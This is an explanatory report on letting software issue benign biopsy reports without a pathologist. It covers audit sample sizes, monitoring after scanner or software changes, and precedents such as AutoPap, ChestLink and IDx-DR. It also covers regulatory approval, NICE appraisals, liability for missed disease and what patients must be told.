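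Focus checks and delegation criteria can catch some of these errors, but only the kinds that somebody foresaw, while a pathologist can notice others. A pathologist's quick look is therefore most useful for gross errors and least useful for diseases such as microscopic colitis, which can be subtle even in a full reading.

Cervical screening laboratories faced a similar choice between quickly rechecking every smear that a first reader had called negative and fully rechecking a few. *Technological advances*, a history of the Welsh programme, describes a recommendation to re-screen every negative or inadequate smear for 60 seconds. Its proponents preferred this to re-reading 10% of negative smears at normal speed because it was just as good at preventing missed abnormalities. That is plausible even if a quick look overlooks many abnormalities, since fully re-reading 10% of smears can catch at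 most a tenth of the misses.

Re-screening smears does seem to have been a poor way to find missed abnormalities. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* cites evidence that it caught only 30% of them when slight changes were included, and none of the more serious ones. Most American laboratories that relied on re-screening reported sensitivities well above 95%, but large blinded studies put the true figure at around 80%. The laboratories' estimates were too high because the second reader missed many of the same abnormalities as the first.

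If a pathologist's quick look at bowel biopsies also caught 30% of the misses, it would find about 20 of the 65 and take about 17 hours. That is roughly 50 minutes for each missed disease found, which seems worthwhile. But the other 45 patients would still get a wrong report, which would now carry a pathologist's name.

The 30% figure is a guess for biopsies, so a laboratory would need to measure its own. At least two Welsh laboratories measured theirs for smears by slipping known positives in among the negatives. About 100 such slides would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points, and might also keep the pathologists alert. A laboratory could also do the quick look before the main reading, then count how many of the abnormal slides found in the main reading the quick look had missed. For biopsies, the pathologist would take the quick look at the AI-negative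 slides mixed with some flagged ones, without seeing the software's answers.

### Auditing a random sample

Instead of checking every AI-negative biopsy, pathologists could fully read a random sample. The laboratory could then estimate how often the software was wrong, but the readings would directly protect only the patients in the sample. In the bowel example, a 10% sample would include about six or seven of the 65 wrong reports. The other patients would benefit only if the results led the laboratory to change the threshold or stop using the software.

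The sample has to be random because the reports that clinicians question are not typical. The auditors should also read the slides without knowing that the software had cleared them, and be free to order extra stains. Mixing the audit slides into the ordinary workload would make this easier.

An audit that finds no missed disease can only set an upper limit on the software's miss rate. If the true miss rate among AI-only reports is *p*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* audited cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the upper 95% confidence limit for the miss rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, a laboratory needs about 3,000 audited cases with no misses.

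If the laboratory issues 1,990 AI-only reports a year, a 10% audit covers 199 of them, and reaching 3,000 takes 15 years:

| Share audited | Cases a year | Upper limit after one clean year | Years to reach 3,000 clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 199 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 25% | 498 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 50% | 995 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 100% | 1,990 | 0.15% | 1.5 |

A single miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700 cases, or 24 years at 10%. The calculation assumes that the auditors find every missed disease. If they find only 60%, the laboratory needs 5,000 clean cases, and if they find 30%, it needs 10,000. An audit by pathologists who tend to miss the same diseases as the software would repeat the mistake of the American smear laboratories.

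A small audit is much better at detecting bad software than at proving that software is good. If 65 of 1,990 reports were wrong, as in the bowel example, an audit of 10% of reports would have only about a one in 700 chance of finding no misses in its first year. The laboratory would expect to find six or seven that year and would probably find the first within a few months.

It therefore makes sense to audit every AI-only report at first, then reduce the share if the results are good. Laboratories could also pool their audits: 15 laboratories checking 199 cases each per year would together check about 3,000. But a good pooled result could hide poor performance by the software at one hospital. Even 3,000 cases without an error would give little evidence about how well the software detects a rare disease that only a handful of those patients had. A laboratory could audit more biopsies from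 patients at higher risk, such as those with chronic watery diarrhoea, and allow for this when estimating the overall error rate.

### Why missed disease comes to light late

An audit is important because ordinary practice uncovers wrong benign reports slowly, and misses some entirely. A false alarm goes to a pathologist, who corrects it within days. A patient with a wrong benign report usually has no reason to have another biopsy soon, and the report may make the doctor less likely to suspect disease. A small prostate cancer might go unnoticed until the man's PSA rises years later. Someone with missed colitis may return sooner because the symptoms continue, but a doctor might attribute them to irritable bowel syndrome.

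If the first serious miss was discovered only after three years, the laboratory in the example would already have issued nearly 6,000 AI-only reports. At the same error rate, about 195 of them would be wrong.

Linking the reports to a cancer registry would find some of these patients without waiting for a complaint. The laboratory could search for people who had an AI-only benign report and later developed cancer in the same organ, then retrieve the original slides. Pathologists would need to review these slides mixed with others from patients who stayed well, because knowing about the later cancer makes a doubtful spot look more suspicious.

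Software error would probably not explain most cancers found after an AI-only benign report. The needle may have missed the tumour, or the tumour may have developed afterwards. In the earlier study of 87 men whose prostate cancer followed a negative biopsy, pathologists had overlooked cancer in only two. A fair test would therefore compare the rate of later cancer after AI-only benign reports with the rate after pathologists' benign reports, in patients with similar risks. Cancer registries would also not record colitis, infections and other diseases that are not cancer.

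Repeat biopsies can provide earlier evidence of missed disease, because whenever one shows disease, the laboratory can re-examine the patient's previous AI-negative slides. But doctors repeat biopsies mainly in patients who still worry them, so the results cannot give the miss rate for all patients. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* describes a similar delay in bowel screening, where some cancers appear only at a surveillance colonoscopy or after symptoms develop.

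Jia and colleagues also want long-term follow-up to check whether AI-only reporting systematically disadvantages any demographic group. This would need many patients, because even a large difference between groups could reflect only a few cases of missed disease.

### After a change of scanner, stain or software

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, a 2024 review, calls for continuous monitoring of laboratories that use AI, much as regulators monitor new drugs after approval. Unlike a drug, software can suddenly perform differently when a laboratory replaces a scanner, changes its stain or installs an update. Audits that found no problems before the change may no longer apply. A 10% audit that needs 15 years would almost certainly outlast the software version it was meant to test.

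Before restarting AI-only reports, a laboratory could test the changed system on a fixed set of biopsies with known diagnoses. Staff would rescan the same glass slides to test a new scanner, and cut fresh sections from the same tissue blocks to test a new stain. They could reuse the stored images to test a software update. The set should include many diseases that are difficult for the software to identify, because it could still identify every obvious cancer after a harmful change. Once AI-only reporting resumes, the laboratory could audit every such report for a while, as it did when it first introduced them.

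Between changes, the laboratory can monitor the share of biopsies that the software clears. In the bowel example, the software clears about 38 of 192 biopsies a week, and that number would usually vary between 27 and 49 by chance. A week with 65 would be a good reason to stop and investigate. But if the software began to miss twice as many abnormal biopsies, it would clear only about one extra biopsy a week, which nobody would notice. That kind of failure would show up only if pathologists read cleared slides or patients were followed up.

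Simple technical faults need monitoring too. Browning and colleagues excluded 14 of 1,660 cases because of problems with the AI platform, such as slides that had not uploaded. Such faults are an inconvenience when a pathologist reports every case, but with AI-only reporting a case could appear benign because the one slide with cancer never reached the software. The system would therefore have to confirm that it had analysed every slide before issuing a result.

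## Approval, liability and earlier systems that issued unreviewed normal results

Machines can already issue a normal result for other kinds of test without a human reading. The cervical smear is the closest of these tests to a biopsy.

### Cervical smears

Since 1998, American laboratories have been allowed to leave some cervical smears unread. A smear is a slide of loose cells that a trained screener checks for abnormalities. AutoPap, made by NeoPath, scanned each slide and scored how likely it was to be abnormal.

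The US FDA first approved AutoPap in September 1995, only for rechecking slides that people had already read. NeoPath then asked for permission to have AutoPap read slides first. An FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and asked for prospective comparisons with ordinary reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. After NeoPath supplied more data, the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. The FDA approved this use on 5 May 1998, according to a copy of its record on beudamed.

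According to the FDA's text for a slightly later version, which PubAnnotation reproduces, AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing no further review. It also had to select at least 15% of all slides, those most likely to have been misread, for a second manual review. Of 1,000 slides, a laboratory could therefore leave 250 unread, read 750 once and reread 150, making 900 readings. Without AutoPap, it would have made about 1,090, because American rules require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of negative smears.

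In NeoPath's trial of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, AutoPap led to fewer missed abnormalities and fewer false alarms than then-current practice, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. However, this result is for the whole process, and the targeted rereading may have found enough extra disease to make up for any that AutoPap missed on the unread slides. The trial therefore does not show that leaving slides unread was harmless in itself.

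*MAVARIC* (2011), a large British trial by Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, compared manual reading with automation-assisted reading of samples from about 73,000 women. One of the two systems tested was FocalPoint, the later name for AutoPap. Automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for moderate or severe precancerous changes and cancer, and mainly for this reason Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing it. But FocalPoint's "no further review" category, the slides left unread, was very reliable. If laboratories had used it only for routine screening samples, they would have missed less than 1% of these abnormalities. Most of the lost sensitivity therefore probably came from slides that people read after the machine had directed them to particular areas.

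This is the best evidence that a machine can safely clear some slides by itself, and Kitchener and colleagues thought the category deserved further study. The trial did not lead to routine use in England, where laboratories now test samples for human papillomavirus (HPV) first and examine the cells only if the virus is present. The smears they read are therefore much more likely to be abnormal than those in the trial, which makes it harder to clear a quarter of them safely.

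AccessGUDID's *BD FocalPoint*, an entry in the American device database, still lists a FocalPoint model as in commercial distribution. The FDA approved a hardware change in November 2021 under AutoPap's original approval number, according to beudamed. In a March 2022 revision of the manual, FocalPoint's current owner, BD (2022), removed the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. Newer American software has also moved away from leaving slides unread. The FDA describes the AI in Hologic's Genius system as assisting the review of smear images.

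A missed abnormality is less dangerous in a smear than in a biopsy. Most women who have a routine smear are healthy, precancerous changes usually take years to become cancer, and a woman with a normal result gets another invitation a few years later. A doctor usually takes a biopsy because something already looks wrong, and a benign result may end the investigation.

### Chest X-rays and mammograms

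ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark in 2022 for reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. The software recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72% for the radiologists' original reports. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so it would have correctly removed 7.8% of all the X-rays from the radiologists' workload. It also cleared the ten abnormal X-rays it missed, so about one in 13 of its normal reports would have been wrong. One of those ten X-rays showed a critical abnormality.

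Different software cleared more X-rays in a British study. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) covered 4,654 X-rays requested by general practitioners at two NHS trusts. The software classified 930 (20%) as normal with high confidence, and 36 of these were abnormal, for an NPV of 96%, close to the figure in the bowel example. Auditing radiologists judged none of the 36 abnormalities clinically significant. However, the researchers worked for the software's developer, and a sample of 930 is too small to rule out a serious miss in about one in 300 cleared X-rays.

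The NHS is expanding a more cautious use of AI. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) announces £20 million to give every NHS trust in England chest X-ray AI by 2029, as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists. About half of trusts already have these tools.

In *An Artificial Intelligence–based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer*, Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) simulated a rule-out scheme on 114,421 past screening examinations from Denmark. No radiologist read the mammograms with the lowest AI scores, and women with the highest scores went straight for further tests. Radiologists would have had 62.6% fewer examinations to read. The scheme would have detected 779 cancers, compared with 791 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and caused about a quarter fewer false alarms.

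The strongest trial evidence is for a scheme that still uses radiologists. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomised more than 105,000 women, one radiologist read low-risk mammograms and two read high-risk ones. In results published in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screening rounds with AI, compared with 1.76 under standard double reading. This supports replacing the second reader, but the trial did not test leaving low-risk mammograms unread.

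Disease is usually much more common among people who have a biopsy than among those who have either of these tests. About 1% of the Danish women had a cancer found at screening or before the next round, so a high NPV would be easy to achieve. At the Articulate Pro hospitals, about four in five prostate cases were abnormal. Bowel biopsies from patients whose endoscopy looked normal are more like a screening test, as are duodenal biopsies, about three quarters of which are normal.

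The tests also differ in what happens after a miss:

| Test | Share that no specialist would read | Next likely chance to find a missed disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical smear with AutoPap | Up to 25% | The next routine smear |
| Chest X-ray with ChestLink | About 8% in Denmark | Another X-ray or a CT scan if symptoms continue |
| Mammogram in the Danish simulation | About 63% | The next screening round |
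| Large bowel biopsy in the earlier example | About 20% | None scheduled for many patients |

### What regulators have approved

At least three devices had approval for autonomous use before 2025, so Jia and colleagues' statement that year that none did is wrong as a general claim. AutoPap had permission to clear smears in 1998. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without an eye specialist. Patients with a negative result return for another test in a year. ChestLink had permission to report X-rays in 2022.

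The most interesting exception for British hospitals is DERM, which assesses images of skin lesions. In 2025, NICE recommended it for NHS use while hospitals collect more evidence. Patients can be discharged after a DERM assessment without a dermatologist reviewing the lesion. These patients have been urgently referred for suspected cancer, so DERM is not limited to people who are probably healthy. However, it is used to decide who needs to see a specialist and perhaps have a biopsy, whereas AI-only reporting would replace a pathologist's reading of the biopsy.

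Jia and colleagues' statement still appears to be correct for tissue biopsies. As of December 2026, no regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom seems to have approved software to issue benign or normal biopsy reports without a pathologist.

The FDA has authorised prostate software to check slides after a pathologist has reviewed them, whereas AI-only reporting would remove the pathologist's review of benign slides. Paige Prostate, authorised in 2021, points out a suspicious spot after the pathologist has reviewed the slide. Galen Second Read, made by Ibex, is for slides that a pathologist has already called benign, according to a summary of its FDA clearance by Innolitics. With its help, pathologists' sensitivity on those slides rose from zero to 36.3%. It started at zero because the pathologists had called all of these slides benign, including those with cancer.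 Across all slides, sensitivity rose by 3.5 percentage points and specificity fell by 3.2.

In the EU, a manufacturer states the intended purpose of its product, and the CE mark covers only that purpose. The United Kingdom still accepts CE marks. By April 2026, three of the eight products in NICE's prostate appraisal had a CE mark under the current EU regulation. Three had marks under an older directive, which let many manufacturers certify their own products, and two had none. All eight are for use with a pathologist's oversight, so a hospital that used one for AI-only reports would be using it outside its intended purpose. The hospital would then find it difficult to blame the manufacturer for a missed cancer.

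A manufacturer could seek approval for a wider use, but it would need evidence for that use. NeoPath's approval to use AutoPap for rechecking smears, for example, did not cover reading them first. Approval for that took almost three more years and a trial of the complete workflow. A biopsy program might similarly need to show what happens to patients when nobody reads the slides it clears, because accuracy figures for assisted reading would not be enough.

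### Who has to sign a tissue report

Even if the FDA approved an AI-only product, American laboratories could not use it to issue biopsy reports without a pathologist unless the government changed federal laboratory rules. These rules require a qualified person to sign every tissue pathology report. If the signature is electronic, the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis must authorise it, so a pathologist could not set up the system to apply their signature automatically.

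Britain does not seem to have an equivalent law reserving biopsy reports for doctors, and trained laboratory scientists already report some of them. Hospital laboratories also release many routine blood results automatically if they fall within set limits. The main controls on biopsy reports are professional guidance and accreditation by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which inspects laboratories against an international standard. A laboratory planning AI-only reports would probably have to satisfy UKAS that it had validated the whole process and made named people responsible for it.

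The legal position of a pathologist or laboratory using AI is unclear enough that one of the Royal College of Pathologists' experts asked NICE for a brief account of it. NICE's *Response to stakeholder organisation comments on the draft remit and draft scope* (2026) records the request. NICE added material on accreditation and data security to the final scope, but nothing on legal responsibility. Any uncertainty about the legal position when a pathologist signs the report is greater for AI-only reports, which nobody signs.

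### NICE's appraisals of prostate and breast AI

NICE is conducting two appraisals that will influence which biopsy software the NHS buys. Neither considers AI-only reporting, and both scopes require a pathologist to oversee final decisions.

NICE added this requirement to the prostate scope in response to the charity Prostate Cancer UK, which said the draft should be clearer that none of the tools is intended to make final decisions without a pathologist. None of the companies that commented asked NICE to consider AI-only reports. Aiforia, which makes one of the eight products, described its software as keeping pathologists "in the driving seat". The companies may still be interested in AI-only reporting but see little point in asking for a use that their products are not approved for.

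The same Royal College of Pathologists expert, an enthusiastic early adopter who leads the Articulate Pro study and uses Paige Prostate in practice, wrote that the aim at this stage was to make the best use of pathologists' time "rather than replacing pathologist time with AI". The expert also wanted NICE to put more emphasis on safety and less on cost, and cited work with patients showing that they value having a human involved.

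NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to assist histopathology for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026), the scope for the second appraisal, uses "triage" to mean moving some cases up the queue and ordering extra stains early. Pathologists often have to read a breast cancer biopsy on two separate days, because they order the stains that guide treatment only after finding invasive cancer. If software recognised the cancer first, the stains could be ready when the pathologist opened the case. Clinical experts told NICE that this would be the most useful function. It saves time on malignant biopsies rather than the benign ones covered by AI-only reporting.

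The breast appraisal also covers less than half of breast biopsies. About 30,000 of the 65,000 that NHS laboratories tested in 2023–24 came from outside the breast screening programme. NICE cannot make recommendations for screening biopsies, which are the responsibility of the UK National Screening Committee. NICE's *Response to stakeholder organisation comments on the draft remit and draft scope* (2026) records objections from Roche and NHS England that pathologists examine both groups of biopsies in much the same way. NICE will still consider evidence from screening patients, but even if it later assessed AI-only reports for breast biopsies, the committee would have to decide whether they could be used in screening.

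Neither appraisal has produced guidance yet. NICE scheduled the prostate committee meeting for 18 November 2026 and expects to publish the prostate guidance on 21 April 2027 and the breast guidance on 17 June 2027. NHS England has already consulted suppliers about AI for both kinds of biopsy, with an estimated one-year contract starting in July 2027. NICE's backing of five AI tools for prostate cancer, reported in October 2026, covers MRI scans and not biopsies (pharmaphorum, *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*).

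If NICE recommends the software, AI-only reporting could become easier to introduce later, because more laboratories would have the software and could collect results on biopsies it classed as negative. These results would be most useful if pathologists recorded their diagnosis before seeing the software's output, which they did not have to do in the later phase of Articulate Pro.

### The professional colleges

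The Royal College of Pathologists supports AI that improves patient care. In its position statement, which NICE cites in both scopes, the College hopes that AI will free pathologists from routine and repetitive work. That could include reading normal biopsies, so the statement leaves some room for AI-only reports, but it discusses AI as a way of assisting pathologists. The College also says that laboratories should audit AI-assisted reports and that patients need more say in how the NHS uses AI. Its expert was more explicit about keeping pathologists in charge in comments to NICE, but these are one person's comments and not College policy.

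The College of American Pathologists inspects laboratories partly to check that they meet the federal rules, including the rule on signatures. It also treats AI as a tool for pathologists to validate and oversee. Both colleges represent pathologists, whose work the software would partly replace, so they have a reason besides patient safety to be cautious about AI-only reports. But their members would also have to deal with the errors.

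### Who would answer for a missed disease

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that keeping a clinician in charge of the final decision, the usual answer to worries about AI, can be unfair to the clinician. They describe a doctor who receives a recommendation from software but can't see how it was reached. If the doctor follows bad advice or rejects good advice, the patient's lawyers can say that the doctor should have known better. Suing the developer is usually harder, so the clinician may absorb the blame for a fault in the software.

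A half-minute check of AI-negative biopsies is an obvious example. Jia, who also co-wrote the liability sink paper, has proposed delegation criteria that avoid this by giving some decisions entirely to the software. With AI-only reporting, no pathologist would read the slide, so none could be negligent in reading it.

Responsibility would then move to the hospital and the developer. NHS hospitals already pay compensation when their employees are negligent, so the change would affect a consultant's finances less than their professional record. A patient could argue that the hospital had chosen unsuitable software, set the threshold too low or failed to audit the results. The people who made these decisions about the system had time to consider them, so it is fairer to blame them than a pathologist who spent half a minute on one slide.

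English courts have been strict about wrong normal results. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), screeners had reported three women's cervical smears as negative, and the women later developed cancer. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence. The experts had agreed that a screener should not call a smear negative without absolute confidence. Software that clears biopsies at a 99% target cannot literally meet that standard. A court might instead ask whether the hospital had acted reasonably in using the software, but this will remain uncertain until a case comes up.

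Under product liability law, a patient could win compensation from the developer without proving negligence, but would have to show that the software was defective. British patients may not have this option, because it is uncertain whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software that is not part of a physical product. A new EU directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It also helps claimants when a product is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult.

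Even then, a missed disease would not prove that the software was defective. If a developer says its program misses 1% of abnormal biopsies and an audit confirms this, the software would be working as advertised when it missed the 65 biopsies in the bowel example. If the hospital had also chosen and monitored the software carefully, a seriously harmed patient might have no successful claim against anyone.

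A patient whose cancer is missed may already have no negligence claim, since a pathologist can miss a very subtle cancer without being negligent. AI-only reporting would make the most difference when the cancer is obvious. A pathologist who overlooked one of the three aggressive cancers that Blilie and colleagues' program missed would probably lose in court. If the program had cleared the same biopsy in an AI-only report, the hospital could argue that the program's overall miss rate was lower than that of pathologists. A patient whose cancer any pathologist would have seen would find that argument hard to accept.

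A developer could accept liability in advance. The company behind IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance for its autonomous results, and the American Medical Association says developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis. A hospital could require the same in its contract. The developer would probably raise the price to cover the insurance, which would reduce any saving, and might exclude slides with poor staining or an incomplete request form. A small company might also be unable to pay if one fault affected hundreds of patients. Hospitals could avoid these disputes by compensating patients for any serious miss without asking who was at fault, but then the NHS would pay for a developer's mistakes.

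AI-only reporting could also create new liability sinks. The laboratory head who approved the system might be blamed for all its errors. The doctor who requested the biopsy could be in an even worse position, because COBIx's safeguards depend on the request form mentioning a transplant or an abnormal endoscopy. If a busy endoscopist left this out and the software missed the disease, the hospital or developer could blame the endoscopist for the omission. At present, an endoscopist can reasonably expect a pathologist to notice some diseases that the form does not mention.

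A hospital could reduce this risk by making the important questions compulsory and sending any incomplete request to a pathologist. It could also agree in writing, before the first AI-only report, who is responsible for the threshold, the request information and the audit. Most men in the British prostate survey rated knowing who was responsible as important, so they would probably have wanted to see that agreement.

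### What patients would have to be told

British hospitals do not usually tell patients which pathologist will read their biopsy or what equipment the laboratory uses. They would have a weak case for treating AI-only reporting as another laboratory method, because patients expect a person to examine the slide and most of those surveyed were uncomfortable with an unchecked result.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the leading British case on consent, the Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about a treatment's material risks and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant. The case was about childbirth, and courts do not seem to have decided whether the same duty covers how a laboratory reads a biopsy. But if a hospital offers a choice between software and a pathologist,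 many patients would think that choice significant.

Data protection law may give patients a more direct right. The EU and the UK both restrict significant decisions about people that a computer makes alone, especially those based on health data, and the people affected can generally ask for a human to intervene. The UK loosened its rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept this right and the tighter limits for health data.

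It is debatable whether an AI-only report counts as an automated decision. A hospital could argue that the report is only information and that the urologist or endoscopist decides what to do next. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A urologist who discharges a man because software called his biopsy benign relies on the software in a similar way. British courts do not have to follow the ruling, but a hospital would be safer to assume that patients can ask for a human reading.

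The patient would need the information before the biopsy, because nobody knows at that stage whether the software will clear it. A leaflet could say that software may report the biopsy without a pathologist, how often the software and pathologists each miss disease, and how to ask for a pathologist instead. The miss rates should be for the patient's type of biopsy. For prostate biopsies, the leaflet would also have to explain that the software might classify a suspicious finding as benign.

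The biopsy report should say that no pathologist has looked at the slide. This matters to clinicians as well as patients, because a doctor who knows it may be quicker to question a result that does not fit the symptoms. It matters even more if the result goes straight to the NHS App, where a patient might read it before speaking to anyone. If an audit later finds a missed disease, the hospital should tell the patient. English hospitals already have a legal duty to be open about errors that cause significant harm.

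Letting patients ask for a pathologist would reduce the time saved. In the bowel example, the saving would fall from 71 hours to about 57 if a fifth of the patients with AI-only reports did so. Patients who read leaflets carefully and are confident dealing with hospitals would probably ask most often, so others could get fewer human readings for reasons unrelated to their risk. The hospital could partly correct this by having clinicians offer the choice in person.

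Patients should also be able to ask for a pathologist's reading after they receive the result. The laboratory keeps the slide and its image, so a pathologist could read them months later. Someone whose diarrhoea continues after a normal report has a better reason to ask than most people do before the biopsy, and is more likely to have a disease that the software missed.
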